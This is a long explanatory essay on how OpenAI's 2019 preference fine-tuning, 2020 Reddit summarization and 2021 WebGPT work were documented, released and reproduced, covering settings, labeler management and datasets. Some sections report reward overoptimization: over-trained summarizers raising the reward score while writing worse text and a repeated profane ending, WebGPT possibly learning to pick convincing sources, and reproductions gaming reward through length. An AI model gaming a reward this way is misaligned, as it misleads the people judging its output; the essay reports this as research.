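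Online collection could have let labelers catch the sign bug that filled a model's output with sexually explicit text, but the researchers didn't use it that way. The policy should maximize r − β log(π/ρ), where the second term is the KL penalty. Reversing the sign of the whole expression would have rewarded the policy for abandoning normal English and produced gibberish. But the bug, introduced in a code reorganization, also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. These two reversals canceled out, so the penalty still worked and the text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeler stop a training run.

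### What OpenAI published

The paper includes nearly all the main training settings:

| Setting | Style tasks | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Reward model learning rate | 0.0000177 | 0.0000177 |
| Reward model batch size | 8 | 32 |
| Passes over the labels | 1 | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000141 | 0.00000707 |
| Policy batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Policy episodes | 2 million | 2 million |
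| PPO passes per batch | 4 | 4 |
| KL penalty | target of 6 or 10 nats | β of 0.03 (Reddit) or 0.1 (news) |

It also covers smaller choices that would be hard to guess. For example, the researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24, so that labelers would see something like complete sentences. The largest omission is the value of N₀, which the paper defines in the online schedule but doesn't give.

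The code contains other details missing from the paper. Huang and colleagues, who rewrote it in 2023, found that it gradually reduces both learning rates to zero during training and rescales the rewards within each batch. Someone working from the paper alone would have used a constant learning rate and might never have found out why their results differed.

According to the README, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in full, the code trains reward models and fine-tunes language models against them. The README warns that OpenAI tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The code works only with offline data and includes no software for collecting labels.

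The release was much more useful for reproducing the style tasks than the summaries. The style tasks needed only offline data collection, so the public code contains their full method. The main summarization models were trained using the online collection system, which OpenAI kept private.

Even for style, a rerun with the smaller model had no published result to match. The paper's human evaluations are all of the 774-million-parameter model, and its only results for the smaller model come from the test in which a classifier replaced the labelers. The released labels also compare outputs from the larger model, but a reward model trained on them has to score the smaller model's writing.

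The paper prints the labelers' very short instructions in full. For the cheerful task, labelers were told to choose the most positive and happy continuation, to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat offensive content as strongly negative. The instructions for Reddit summaries are four short points. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions do not completely define the style tasks, because labelers also learned from comparisons that the researchers had answered themselves. The paper gives the number of these examples as about 100 in one place and about 50, for the style tasks, in another. OpenAI published neither set. For a task as vague as choosing the best summary, labelers probably learned more from those examples than from the four points.

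The labelers worked for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and the paper describes Scale's quality control only in outline. A few trusted labelers first answered a large number of questions. Scale kept the questions they agreed on and mixed them into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. Freelancers who did badly on the tests lost the job.

This system had a flaw that made it a poor fit for the summarization problem. The test questions all used outputs from untuned GPT-2, so they became easier to tell apart from the policy's outputs as the policy changed. A freelancer could in principle have answered the tests carefully and rushed the rest, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

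A competitor could also have hired Scale, but would not have received its test questions or its records of which freelancers were reliable. The paper's label counts also exclude the answers that Scale used for testing and those it threw away. In a short run, according to the researchers, these can easily outnumber the labels needed for training.

### Errors that could mislead a copy

The paper's second and latest version still contains the conflict between 71% and 64%, along with two other errors that matter to someone reproducing the work.

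The formula for the reward model's loss is missing its minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would train the reward model to give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores. The policy would then write whatever labelers liked least, in fluent English, much as it did after the sign bug. A competent programmer would notice the error quickly. With four equally scored outputs, the correct loss is 1.39, and it falls toward zero as the model learns. The printed version starts at −1.39 and can fall without limit. The reward model's accuracy would also drop below the 25% expected from random guessing.

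The main text and appendix also give conflicting figures for labeler agreement. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues write that they agreed with Scale's labelers on the best of four outputs 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% for Reddit summaries. The appendix gives those as the rates at which labelers agreed with one another, and lists the researchers' agreement with labelers as 44% and 38%. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists each kind of pair separately. If so, the researchers agreed with labelers on summaries less often than labelers agreed with one another.

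If so, labelers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 61% of the time. This is the pattern to expect if the labelers shared a standard of their own, such as a preference for copied text. The evidence is modest because the margins of error are wide, at 5 points for the comparison with researchers. But a reader who saw only the main text would have thought the labelers were applying the right standard inconsistently, and might have bought more labels when the better remedy was to train the labelers differently.

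The code and the paper also differ on the KL target. Huang and colleagues list 6 nats for both style tasks in the code they copied, but the target in the paper is 10 nats for the cheerful task. The difference may be deliberate, since the code is for a smaller model. Still, someone trying to match the published samples would have had to discover it, and a run held to 6 nats would have produced text closer to ordinary GPT-2.

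### What became of the release

OpenAI later marked the code as archived and moved the accompanying files from Google's cloud storage to Microsoft's. The README now includes a notice that the code may no longer work. Users had trouble with the files both before and after that notice. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/lm-human-preferences issues and pull requests* lists complaints about a dead link to the new storage, missing book and news data, and refused access to the old storage. The first two appear to predate ChatGPT, so a competitor who tried to use this release in November 2022 might already have found parts of it missing.

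Some of OpenAI's data files are no longer available. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shuyuthriving asked for copies of the missing book passages and Reddit training posts. Huang and colleagues had to use similar public datasets instead. They could run the original code only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 processors, because it needs an old version of TensorFlow that doesn't support newer hardware.

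The human judgments are still available, but missing passages and posts rule out an exact rerun. vwxyzjn's copy of released files, *lm-human-preferences*, has folders for all four tasks, and Hugging Face's *Preference datasets* includes about 6,260 comparisons for each of the style tasks. The missing text is easy to replace with similar text, whereas new comparisons would have required hiring labelers again.

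## Summarization from feedback in 2020 and its released comparisons and models

OpenAI's 2019 summarizers had learned to copy text from their sources. In September 2020, OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al.), a second attempt with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. Labelers preferred the models' summaries of Reddit posts to those the posters had written. OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons and a set of working 1.3-billion-parameter models, but not the training code or the better 6.7-billion-parameter model.

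### What changed after 2019

The researchers started from two base models in the style of GPT-3, the larger nearly nine times the size of the GPT-2 model used in 2019. They first fine-tuned each one to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and PPO trained the policy against the resulting reward model with β = 0.05. Most of the differences from the 2019 system correspond to something that had gone wrong:

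| Problem in 2019 | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Labelers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor | OpenAI trained the labelers itself and kept comparing their answers with its own |
| A bug in any part stopped the online system, and labels came back too fast to check | Labelers worked in large batches, and each policy trained against a fixed reward model |
| Copying the opening of a news article was hard to beat | All the summarization training used Reddit posts, with news kept for testing |
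| Some human-written Reddit summaries were gibberish | Filters cut about 3 million posts to 123,169, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens |
| The policy and the value model shared a network | Each had its own |

Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. When the value model instead shares a network with the policy, early corrections to the value estimates can damage the policy's ability to write. In a direct comparison, separate networks led to clearly higher reward, but they need more memory.

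In 2020, OpenAI always started the policy from the supervised model. In 2019, labelers had preferred the version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, but that was also the version that copied. About 46% of the word pairs in the 2020 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model and 61% for the base model. The smaller policy copied slightly more than its supervised version, at 53% against 49%. The 2019 figures counted whole copied sentences, so the two years can't be compared directly, but the 2020 figures show no similar jump in copying. OpenAI changed too much at once for the paper to show which change was responsible.

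The success of batches surprised some readers. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that agents often behaved bizarrely when all the feedback came at the start, and the blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize* (2020), didn't know how to reconcile the two results. A commenter pointed out that the 2017 system had no KL penalty. The batches also reflected changes in the policy to some extent. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained policy, so it had been trained on the kind of text it would have to score.

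### Better than the people who wrote the posts

In the main evaluation, labelers compared each model's summary with the poster's own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 70%, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

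Part of the larger model's advantage came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. Adjusting for length lowers the larger model's preference rate from 70% to 65%, and length accounts for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and they gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones, and 20% of the supervised model's.

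OpenAI acknowledges that the human-written summaries are a weak baseline, because Reddit users weren't trying to write exemplary summaries. The supervised models were also at a disadvantage, since they learned only from those users. A fairer test would have been to pay labelers to spend as many hours writing good summaries as they spent comparing them, then fine-tune a model on the results. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford this. Their result therefore shows that RLHF beats imitating Reddit users, but not whether it beats imitating skilled writers.

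nostalgebraist raised a related objection. As far as he could tell, the labelers who judged the final models were the same people whose preferences had trained them, so the models had learned those people's tastes and the supervised models hadn't. This is a real limit on the result, though labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on these evaluations, so the tastes were not the labelers' alone. The test shows that the method can teach a model OpenAI's idea of a good summary. It gives less evidence about whether Reddit readers would agree.

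The models had no training in summarizing news, so the researchers used news articles to test whether they had learned anything general. Labelers gave these overall ratings out of 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
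| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model was rated nearly as high as a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. OpenAI also claims that its summaries rate higher than the human-written ones after controlling for length, but this depends on how the adjustment is made. OpenAI estimates that each extra 100 characters raises the rating by 0.87 points for the RLHF model's summaries and 0.14 for the human-written ones. Lengthening the model's summaries to 314 characters, the average for the human-written ones, would raise their rating to 6.46, well above the human-written summaries' 5.54, but that length is more than four standard deviations above the model's average. Shortening the human-written summaries to the model's average of 175 characters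 would lower their rating only to 5.35, still slightly above the model's.

The high rating for the first three sentences also matters for the 2019 results, because the researchers had blamed labelers then for preferring copied news text to human-written summaries. This time they read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the human-written summary, and the researchers found good reasons for it. Thirteen of the 20 summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Some of the labelers' apparent laziness in 2019 may have been a sensible response to bad summaries.

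### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too strongly for the reward model's score. They trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model with different values of β, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Small changes in β had large effects. With the smaller model, the policy drifted 3.8 nats from its starting point at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05.

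Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, higher scores meant worse summaries. The most extreme policy was 250 nats from the supervised model it started from. A summary has at most 48 tokens, so a typical token was at least 180 times as probable under this policy as under the supervised model.

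In OpenAI's example, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. An over-trained summarization model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane request to change a policy that the post never mentions. nostalgebraist noticed that the over-trained samples in the paper kept ending with the same rude phrase. The reward model had apparently come to overvalue that ending, and PPO had trained the summarization model to produce it.

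The best samples scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. Someone reproducing the system could use that level as a rough signal to stop training, though it comes from one task. The reward keeps rising, so it can't show on its own when to stop, and people need to read the model's output at several points during training. The final models used a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 and ended with a KL divergence from the supervised model of 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

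The researchers also tried best-of-n, which samples n summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no reinforcement learning, and the resulting distance from the supervised model follows from a formula:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 64, best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the supervised model. At the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved farther from the supervised model. A team that couldn't get PPO to work could have obtained some of the benefit by sampling, but it would have had to generate n summaries for every one it used. When summaries were chosen by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, they stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than when they were chosen by a reward model.

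### Training the labelers

OpenAI responded to the 2019 copying mainly by managing the labelers itself. It hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and then wrote instructions for the rest. During their paid training, new labelers sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

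The labeling website showed labelers the summaries before the post, and they wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a 9-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool so that OpenAI could compare labelers. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room and during office hours. The researchers sometimes held video calls with them about disagreements, and OpenAI fired the worst performers.

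Labelers' standards can also drift as they gain experience, so most batches included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often labelers preferred the model's summaries would have suggested that their standards were shifting, but the rate stayed about constant.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons that both groups had judged, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 2019 percentages were lower partly because labelers had four options instead of two, so the gap between the two rates is more useful to compare. In 2019, researchers agreed with each other much more often than with labelers, but that gap had disappeared in 2020.

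The 77% comes from summaries by one small supervised model. Across all the training comparisons, the researchers estimate 73%. Good summaries are also harder to tell apart. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time (±6 points). Where OpenAI could test it, a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But OpenAI usually preferred to collect three comparisons with one label each rather than one comparison with three labels.

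### Could an outsider repeat the data collection?

Stiennon and colleagues describe the steps, the scale, the shared questions and the check for drift in enough detail that an outsider could have copied most of the process. They also print the detailed rubrics for the 1-to-7 ratings. For example, a summary with any claim that isn't in the post can get at most 5 for accuracy.

The paper includes only an excerpt of its comparison instructions. The excerpt lists six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Like the 2019 instructions, it doesn't mention copying, but it ranks accuracy third, so a true but uninformative sentence is a weaker choice. It describes how to trade one quality against another as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

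The hardest part to reproduce is the feedback that researchers gave labelers, which consisted of answers and explanations. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes only a few examples of it and doesn't give the level of agreement that a new labeler had to reach. The researchers built the labeling website themselves and published screenshots. A competitor could have written similar software and developed its own standard for summaries, but its labelers would then have taught the model that standard instead of OpenAI's.

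The mix of summaries would also have been difficult to repeat, and probably not worth repeating. OpenAI trained a series of supervised models, reward models and policies, and each batch drew on whichever ones seemed useful at the time. An appendix table lists every pairing, with counts ranging from 12,779 comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one supervised model to 52 for some of the best-of-n versions. The researchers say they had no systematic plan and expect a simpler one would work as well.

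"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports two findings that would have saved money for a team reproducing the work. First, discarding labels that the labeler was unsure about made the reward model worse, and discarding the less reliable labelers' work didn't help. Second, across seven reward model sizes and 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a team with 8,000 comparisons instead of 64,000 would have lost about 3 points, which it could have recovered by using a reward model about four times as large. But the experiment measured only the reward model's accuracy, and nobody trained policies against all these reward models to see whether the summaries got worse.

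### Settings, input format and cost

The appendix gives the main settings for both sizes:

| Setting | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning rate | 0.0000635 | 0.0000283 |
| Supervised batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Reward model learning rate | 0.000015 | 0.000005 |
| Reward model batch size | 64 | 64 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.000015 | 0.000007 |
| PPO batch size | 512 | 256 |
| PPO episodes | 1 million | 1 million |
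| PPO passes per batch | 4 | 4 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The supervised and reward models each trained for one pass over their data. The appendix states how the learning rates fell during training, which the 2019 paper left out. For the reward models, the researchers tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, because both the order of the data and the initial weights affected accuracy, and they used the best models for the main results. A single reward model trained with the published settings would probably be somewhat worse.

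The documented input format is a fixed template of up to 512 tokens, containing the name of the Reddit forum, the title, the post and a final "TL;DR:". Shorter inputs get padding at the beginning, and longer ones have the end of the post cut off at a line break. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020), which describes the released model's uses and limits, warns that a different padding scheme would probably make the summaries worse.

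The settings omit PPO's clipping limit and the reward for a summary that never reaches an end marker. Huang and colleagues, in their 2024 reproduction, filled such gaps from the 2019 code and by guessing. They assumed that PPO reused the roughly 117,000 posts from supervised training, but the original paper's appendix specifies 287,790 posts, of which OpenAI held out about 5%. PPO needs no human-written summary, so OpenAI could include posts whose summaries had failed the filters. The preprint gives the reward model's loss correctly, but the version in the NeurIPS proceedings omits the minus sign, repeating the 2019 mistake.

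Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or five days on 64 GPUs. That excludes the base model, the reward models and the failed runs. Stiennon and colleagues say labeling took "thousands of labeler hours" but don't give a total or an hourly pay rate. At five minutes per comparison, 64,832 comparisons would take about 5,400 hours. A well-funded company could easily have paid for this work, but it would have been too expensive for most university groups.

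### What the repository contains

The README for the code release, also titled *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describes the release as code to run the models. Its commands load a trained model, summarize posts and score the summaries, but none of them train a model. The only code the paper mentions releasing is also "inference code". The 2019 release, by contrast, included training code but only a few small models.

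The repository includes the supervised model, the reward model and the final policy, each with 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the weights of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy without giving a reason in the model card. Anyone with a suitable Nvidia processor could run the smaller policy and check its summaries against the published evaluations, but couldn't rerun the training that produced it.

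The released reward model can favor summaries with irrelevant text added, which matters to anyone training against it. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?", although people there aren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times out of three, while the larger one scored the original higher about three times out of four. Most of the training posts come from advice forums, which probably explains the mistake.

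The comparisons are the most valuable part of the release. Each record includes the post, both summaries, the names of the models that wrote them, the labeler's choice and an anonymous code for the labeler. Many also include a confidence rating and notes the labeler wrote before seeing the post. Researchers can use this data to study how labelers differed. OpenAI also published its 1-to-7 ratings and the filtered Reddit posts. The README doesn't link to the larger set of posts for PPO, but *Filtered TL;DR Dataset*, a later copy on Hugging Face, has a version filtered only on the posts.

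The dataset is somewhat confusing to use. The model card, dated September 2020, says OpenAI was not releasing the comparisons, but the paper and the current README both announce their release. The appendix's table of training data adds up to 64,709 comparisons, close to the figure of 64,832, but the file Huang and colleagues trained on has 92,858. According to the README, batches 3 to 10 were for training and later ones mainly for evaluation, so the extra comparisons probably come from the later batches. Anyone who trained on the whole file would have used more data than OpenAI did, including comparisons OpenAI had collected to test its models.

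The license terms are less clear than the data. The index entry that reproduces the README lists the code's license only as "other", a label for terms that don't match a standard license. The original Reddit collection, assembled by other researchers, is under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution. The README states no separate license for the comparisons or the model weights. The model card advises against commercial use without further testing for performance and bias, but doesn't prohibit it.

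### Why TL;DR became a standard test

Huang and colleagues call TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task, one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF. They chose it because the summaries are short, which makes training fast, and because bad ones usually have obvious faults, such as invented facts or missing information. This makes summaries much easier to judge than long answers to arbitrary questions or hundreds of lines of code.

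The TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts came with demonstrations, comparisons, a trained model to compare against and published results for several model sizes. A researcher could use all of these to test a new training method without hiring anyone to label training data. Copying the opening sentences also works badly on Reddit posts, so a model has to do more to score well than it would on news articles.

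Software developers adopted the task for the same reasons. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* shows readers how to do it with the open-source library trlX, starting with downloading OpenAI's files. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library includes an *RLHF example* that also trains a model to summarize Reddit posts.

TL;DR is a narrow test, however. About two-thirds of the posts in the filtered dataset concern relationships, and every prompt asks for a summary. A team could master it without learning how to choose prompts for a general assistant or how to instruct labelers when requests range from poems to medical advice.

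## WebGPT in 2021 and its released comparisons

In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers open-ended questions. This task is broader than summarization, where the post contains all the information needed. WebGPT searches the web, quotes passages from the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. Nearly all its training questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

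OpenAI eventually released 19,578 comparisons from WebGPT, but not the browser, demonstrations, training code or models. The paper was still useful to outsiders because its best system used no reinforcement learning.

### A browser made of text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a text-only browser they built for GPT-3, which can't see a page or click on a link. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the quotes collected so far, its past actions, the part of the page in view and the number of actions left. It responds with one command to search Bing, follow a link, find text on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop.

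In the paper's example, someone asks how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The model has run a search, opened a page about gifts from crows, quoted a sentence and returned to the results, which leaves 96 of its 100 actions. The summary is its only memory of these steps. When browsing ends, the model is given only the question and its quotes, and writes an answer that cites the quotes.

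The quotes were mainly there to help the labelers. Checking whether an answer is true can take a lot of research, so labelers checked only whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. This made their judgments faster and more consistent. It could also train the model to pick sources that labelers would find convincing, and the researchers saw early signs of this.

### Four training methods

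An untuned GPT-3 doesn't know the browser's commands, so contractors demonstrated them by answering 6,209 questions in a graphical version of the same browser. Labelers also made 21,548 comparisons between answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, which comes to roughly 5,100 hours of work. Nakano and colleagues used this data in four ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which they call behavior cloning, trained GPT-3 to produce the demonstrators' commands and answers.
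- Reward modeling started from the supervised model and used about 16,000 of the comparisons. The other 5,500 or so were for evaluation. Ties counted as half a vote for each answer.
- PPO trained the supervised model to browse and answer, with a score from the reward model at the end and a KL penalty on every token. After each browsing session the policy wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes, which made training about twice as efficient.
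- Best-of-n, or rejection sampling, ran the supervised model 4, 16 or 64 times on the same question and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest.

### Best-of-64 did better than PPO

These are the main results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Highest-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |
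| Best-of-64 | Supervised model | 68% |
| PPO | Supervised model | 58% |

The 56% win rate against the demonstrators is more informative than the result against Reddit answers. A model that only imitates its demonstrators should win at most about half the time, unless it is more consistent than they are, so the model probably learned something extra from the comparisons. Reddit answers are a weaker baseline because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies. For the Reddit test, the researchers removed the model's citations and hired new contractors, who received much shorter instructions.

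WebGPT compared best-of-64 and PPO each with the same supervised model. If preferences combine as the reward model's formula assumes, these results imply that best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time. Applying best-of-64 to the PPO model instead of the supervised one brought little benefit.

Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from supervised and best-of-n models, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also reduces the variety of a model's output, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an April 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, adds that a model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one. A chatbot answering from memory lacks that advantage and would probably gain less from repeated attempts, though the 2020 summarization work had also found best-of-n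 competitive.

Before these tests, the researchers had tuned the supervised model's number of training passes and its sampling temperature (how random its choices are), which removed much of PPO's apparent advantage over it.

### What this meant for a team without PPO code

OpenAI's only public code for training a language model with PPO dated from 2019 and was written for GPT-2. WebGPT's best-of-n result was encouraging for a team that could neither get that code working at a larger scale nor write its own. Best-of-n needs a supervised model, a reward model and a few lines of code to pick the highest-scoring output, with no value model and no β to tune.

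PPO was also slow at OpenAI. Each round collected 65,536 commands and answers and took several hours, and the largest model trained for 18 rounds. The researchers decided when to stop partly by having people compare models that had diverged from the supervised model by different amounts.

Best-of-64 requires 64 browsing sessions per question, which is acceptable in an experiment but expensive in a product with many users. OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost. For a given amount of computing per answer, Nakano and colleagues found it efficient to use 4 samples with their 760-million-parameter model, 16 with the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 with the largest.

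Best-of-n also can't move far from the model it samples, only 3.2 nats at n = 64. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning could typically move about 10 nats before quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move that far. Yet WebGPT's largest PPO model moved about 12 nats and improved less than best-of-64 did with 3.2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later studied best-of-n and PPO using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As each method raised the score from an ordinary reward model, the gold score followed a differently shaped curve. A team therefore couldn't assume that a stopping point that was safe for best-of-n would also be safe for PPO.

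### Settings, browser and labeler instructions

The paper became more useful to outsiders after its first publication. The original version has no comparison dataset, and its table of PPO settings gives little more than a batch size and a learning rate. The revised paper, from June 2022, adds the comparisons and a much longer list. Nakano and colleagues express learning rates as multiples of GPT-3's own, which for the largest model gives these values:

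| Setting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000006 | 0.000001 | 0.00000024 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 | 512 |
| Length of training | 3 passes | 1 pass | 18 rounds |

The revised version also gives β as 0.02 and PPO's clipping limit, which the 2020 summarization paper omits, as 0.2. It also explains several choices. For example, the researchers made only one pass over each PPO batch because they cared more about saving computation than saving samples.

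Both versions list every browser command and name the open-source tools that turned web pages and PDFs into text. They also describe safeguards that someone rebuilding the browser might not think of. The browser removed all links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question. Otherwise the model could have found the original thread and copied the best reply.

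The labeler instructions are more complete than those for the 2020 summaries. The paper links to the full instructions for demonstrations and comparisons, although OpenAI hosted at least the comparison instructions on Google Docs and could have withdrawn them. The paper also describes the comparison procedure. Labelers read one answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and did the same for the other answer. They then rated the pair on several qualities before giving an overall preference on a five-point scale. Unsupported information was the most important fault, followed by failure to answer the core question.

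Training used only the labelers' overall preference, not their other ratings and annotations, and treated "better" and "much better" as the same. For most of the project, labelers could skip everything except the overall rating on 90% of tasks. Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too didn't significantly improve its accuracy. A team copying the procedure could have saved time by collecting fewer annotations, though filling them in occasionally may have taught labelers to read carefully.

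OpenAI employed 56 contractors, ten through Upwork and 46 through the data-labeling company Surge AI. Five of them produced about half the data. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. To monitor agreement, the researchers answered about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler complete the same ones.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI released no code, data or models when it announced WebGPT. It later released the comparisons, but not the browser software, demonstrations, training code or weights that a rerun would have needed. It withheld even the weights of the 760-million-parameter version, which was smaller than the summarization models it had released a year earlier. GPT-3 was available only as an online service.

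With enough work, other researchers could build their own browser and collect their own demonstrations. In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) built a similar browser with ten commands and hired 23 people to answer questions with it in Chinese. Eight inspectors checked the results, and the team published 5,500 demonstrations containing 125,954 browsing actions. The team trained models with up to 10 billion parameters to imitate these demonstrations, and judges rated the models' answers at least as good as human ones 32.5% of the time.

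Qin and colleagues complain that WebGPT "remains mysterious to the community" because its interface, dataset and models weren't public. The complaint is slightly unfair, since the comparisons had been available for almost a year, but the material needed to teach a model to browse was indeed not public.

A team reproducing WebGPT might not have needed all 6,209 demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score by about 0.13, where a one-point advantage corresponds to winning 73% of the time. If that trend held for small datasets, a team with an eighth as many demonstrations would have lost about 0.39 points, less than the roughly 0.75 that best-of-64 added. Collecting those 780 or so demonstrations would have taken about 190 hours.

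It was harder to manage with fewer comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only 0.4. In the 2020 summarization work, model size had mattered more than the amount of data. The trends for model size were noisy, but they suggest that a competitor with too few comparisons couldn't easily have compensated with a larger reward model.

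### What the comparisons could support

Each record in the released file contains a question and two answers, with the quotes used for each answer and a score for how strongly the labeler preferred it. People wrote some of the answers. The file omits the searches and clicks that led to the quotes, so it could help train a model to write a cited answer from passages it is given, but not to find the passages. Unlike the 2020 summarization data, it doesn't identify the labeler who compared the answers or the model that wrote each one.

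The comparisons are less useful for training a different model because a reward model learns only from the differences in its training data. Two WebGPT answers are usually both fluent, on topic, and formatted with the same style of citation, so the labeler's choice might depend on one unsupported claim. A weaker model may repeat itself or give off-topic answers, and the data contains few examples that would teach a reward model to penalize this. WebGPT's own PPO model may have had a mild version of this problem, even though it shared a base model with the systems that wrote most of the training answers.

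A team could at least use these comparisons to train a reward model from its own base model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that RLHF results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so in that respect it is better to release comparisons than a finished reward model. They also found that, for best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark was a good guide to the final results, so a team relying on best-of-n could have chosen its reward model more simply.

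*A Long Way to Go (2023)* reports that researchers outside OpenAI trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons and ran PPO on an openly available supervised model. The reward rose, but mostly because the answers got longer. Among answers of similar length, it improved little. The same thing happened with a set of machine-generated preferences, so the problem may lie more with the method than with OpenAI's data. Still, someone who downloaded the comparisons in 2022 could have run the whole process and ended up with a model that mainly wrote longer answers.

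*WebGLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) did not use them. Its 10-billion-parameter system learned human preferences from votes on question-and-answer forums and used best-of-n instead of PPO. In the paper's human evaluation, it beat the 13-billion-parameter WebGPT and came close to the largest WebGPT model. This is encouraging evidence for the simpler recipe, but it doesn't show that such a system can be rebuilt from publications alone, because OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the training answers.

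Researchers still occasionally use the WebGPT comparisons, mostly for small tests. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning (2026)* evaluates a chatbot trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It takes 100 questions from the WebGPT file and measures, partly by word overlap, how closely the chatbot's answers resemble the ones labelers preferred. Nakano and colleagues had chosen human comparisons because earlier work found word overlap uninformative for ELI5 answers.

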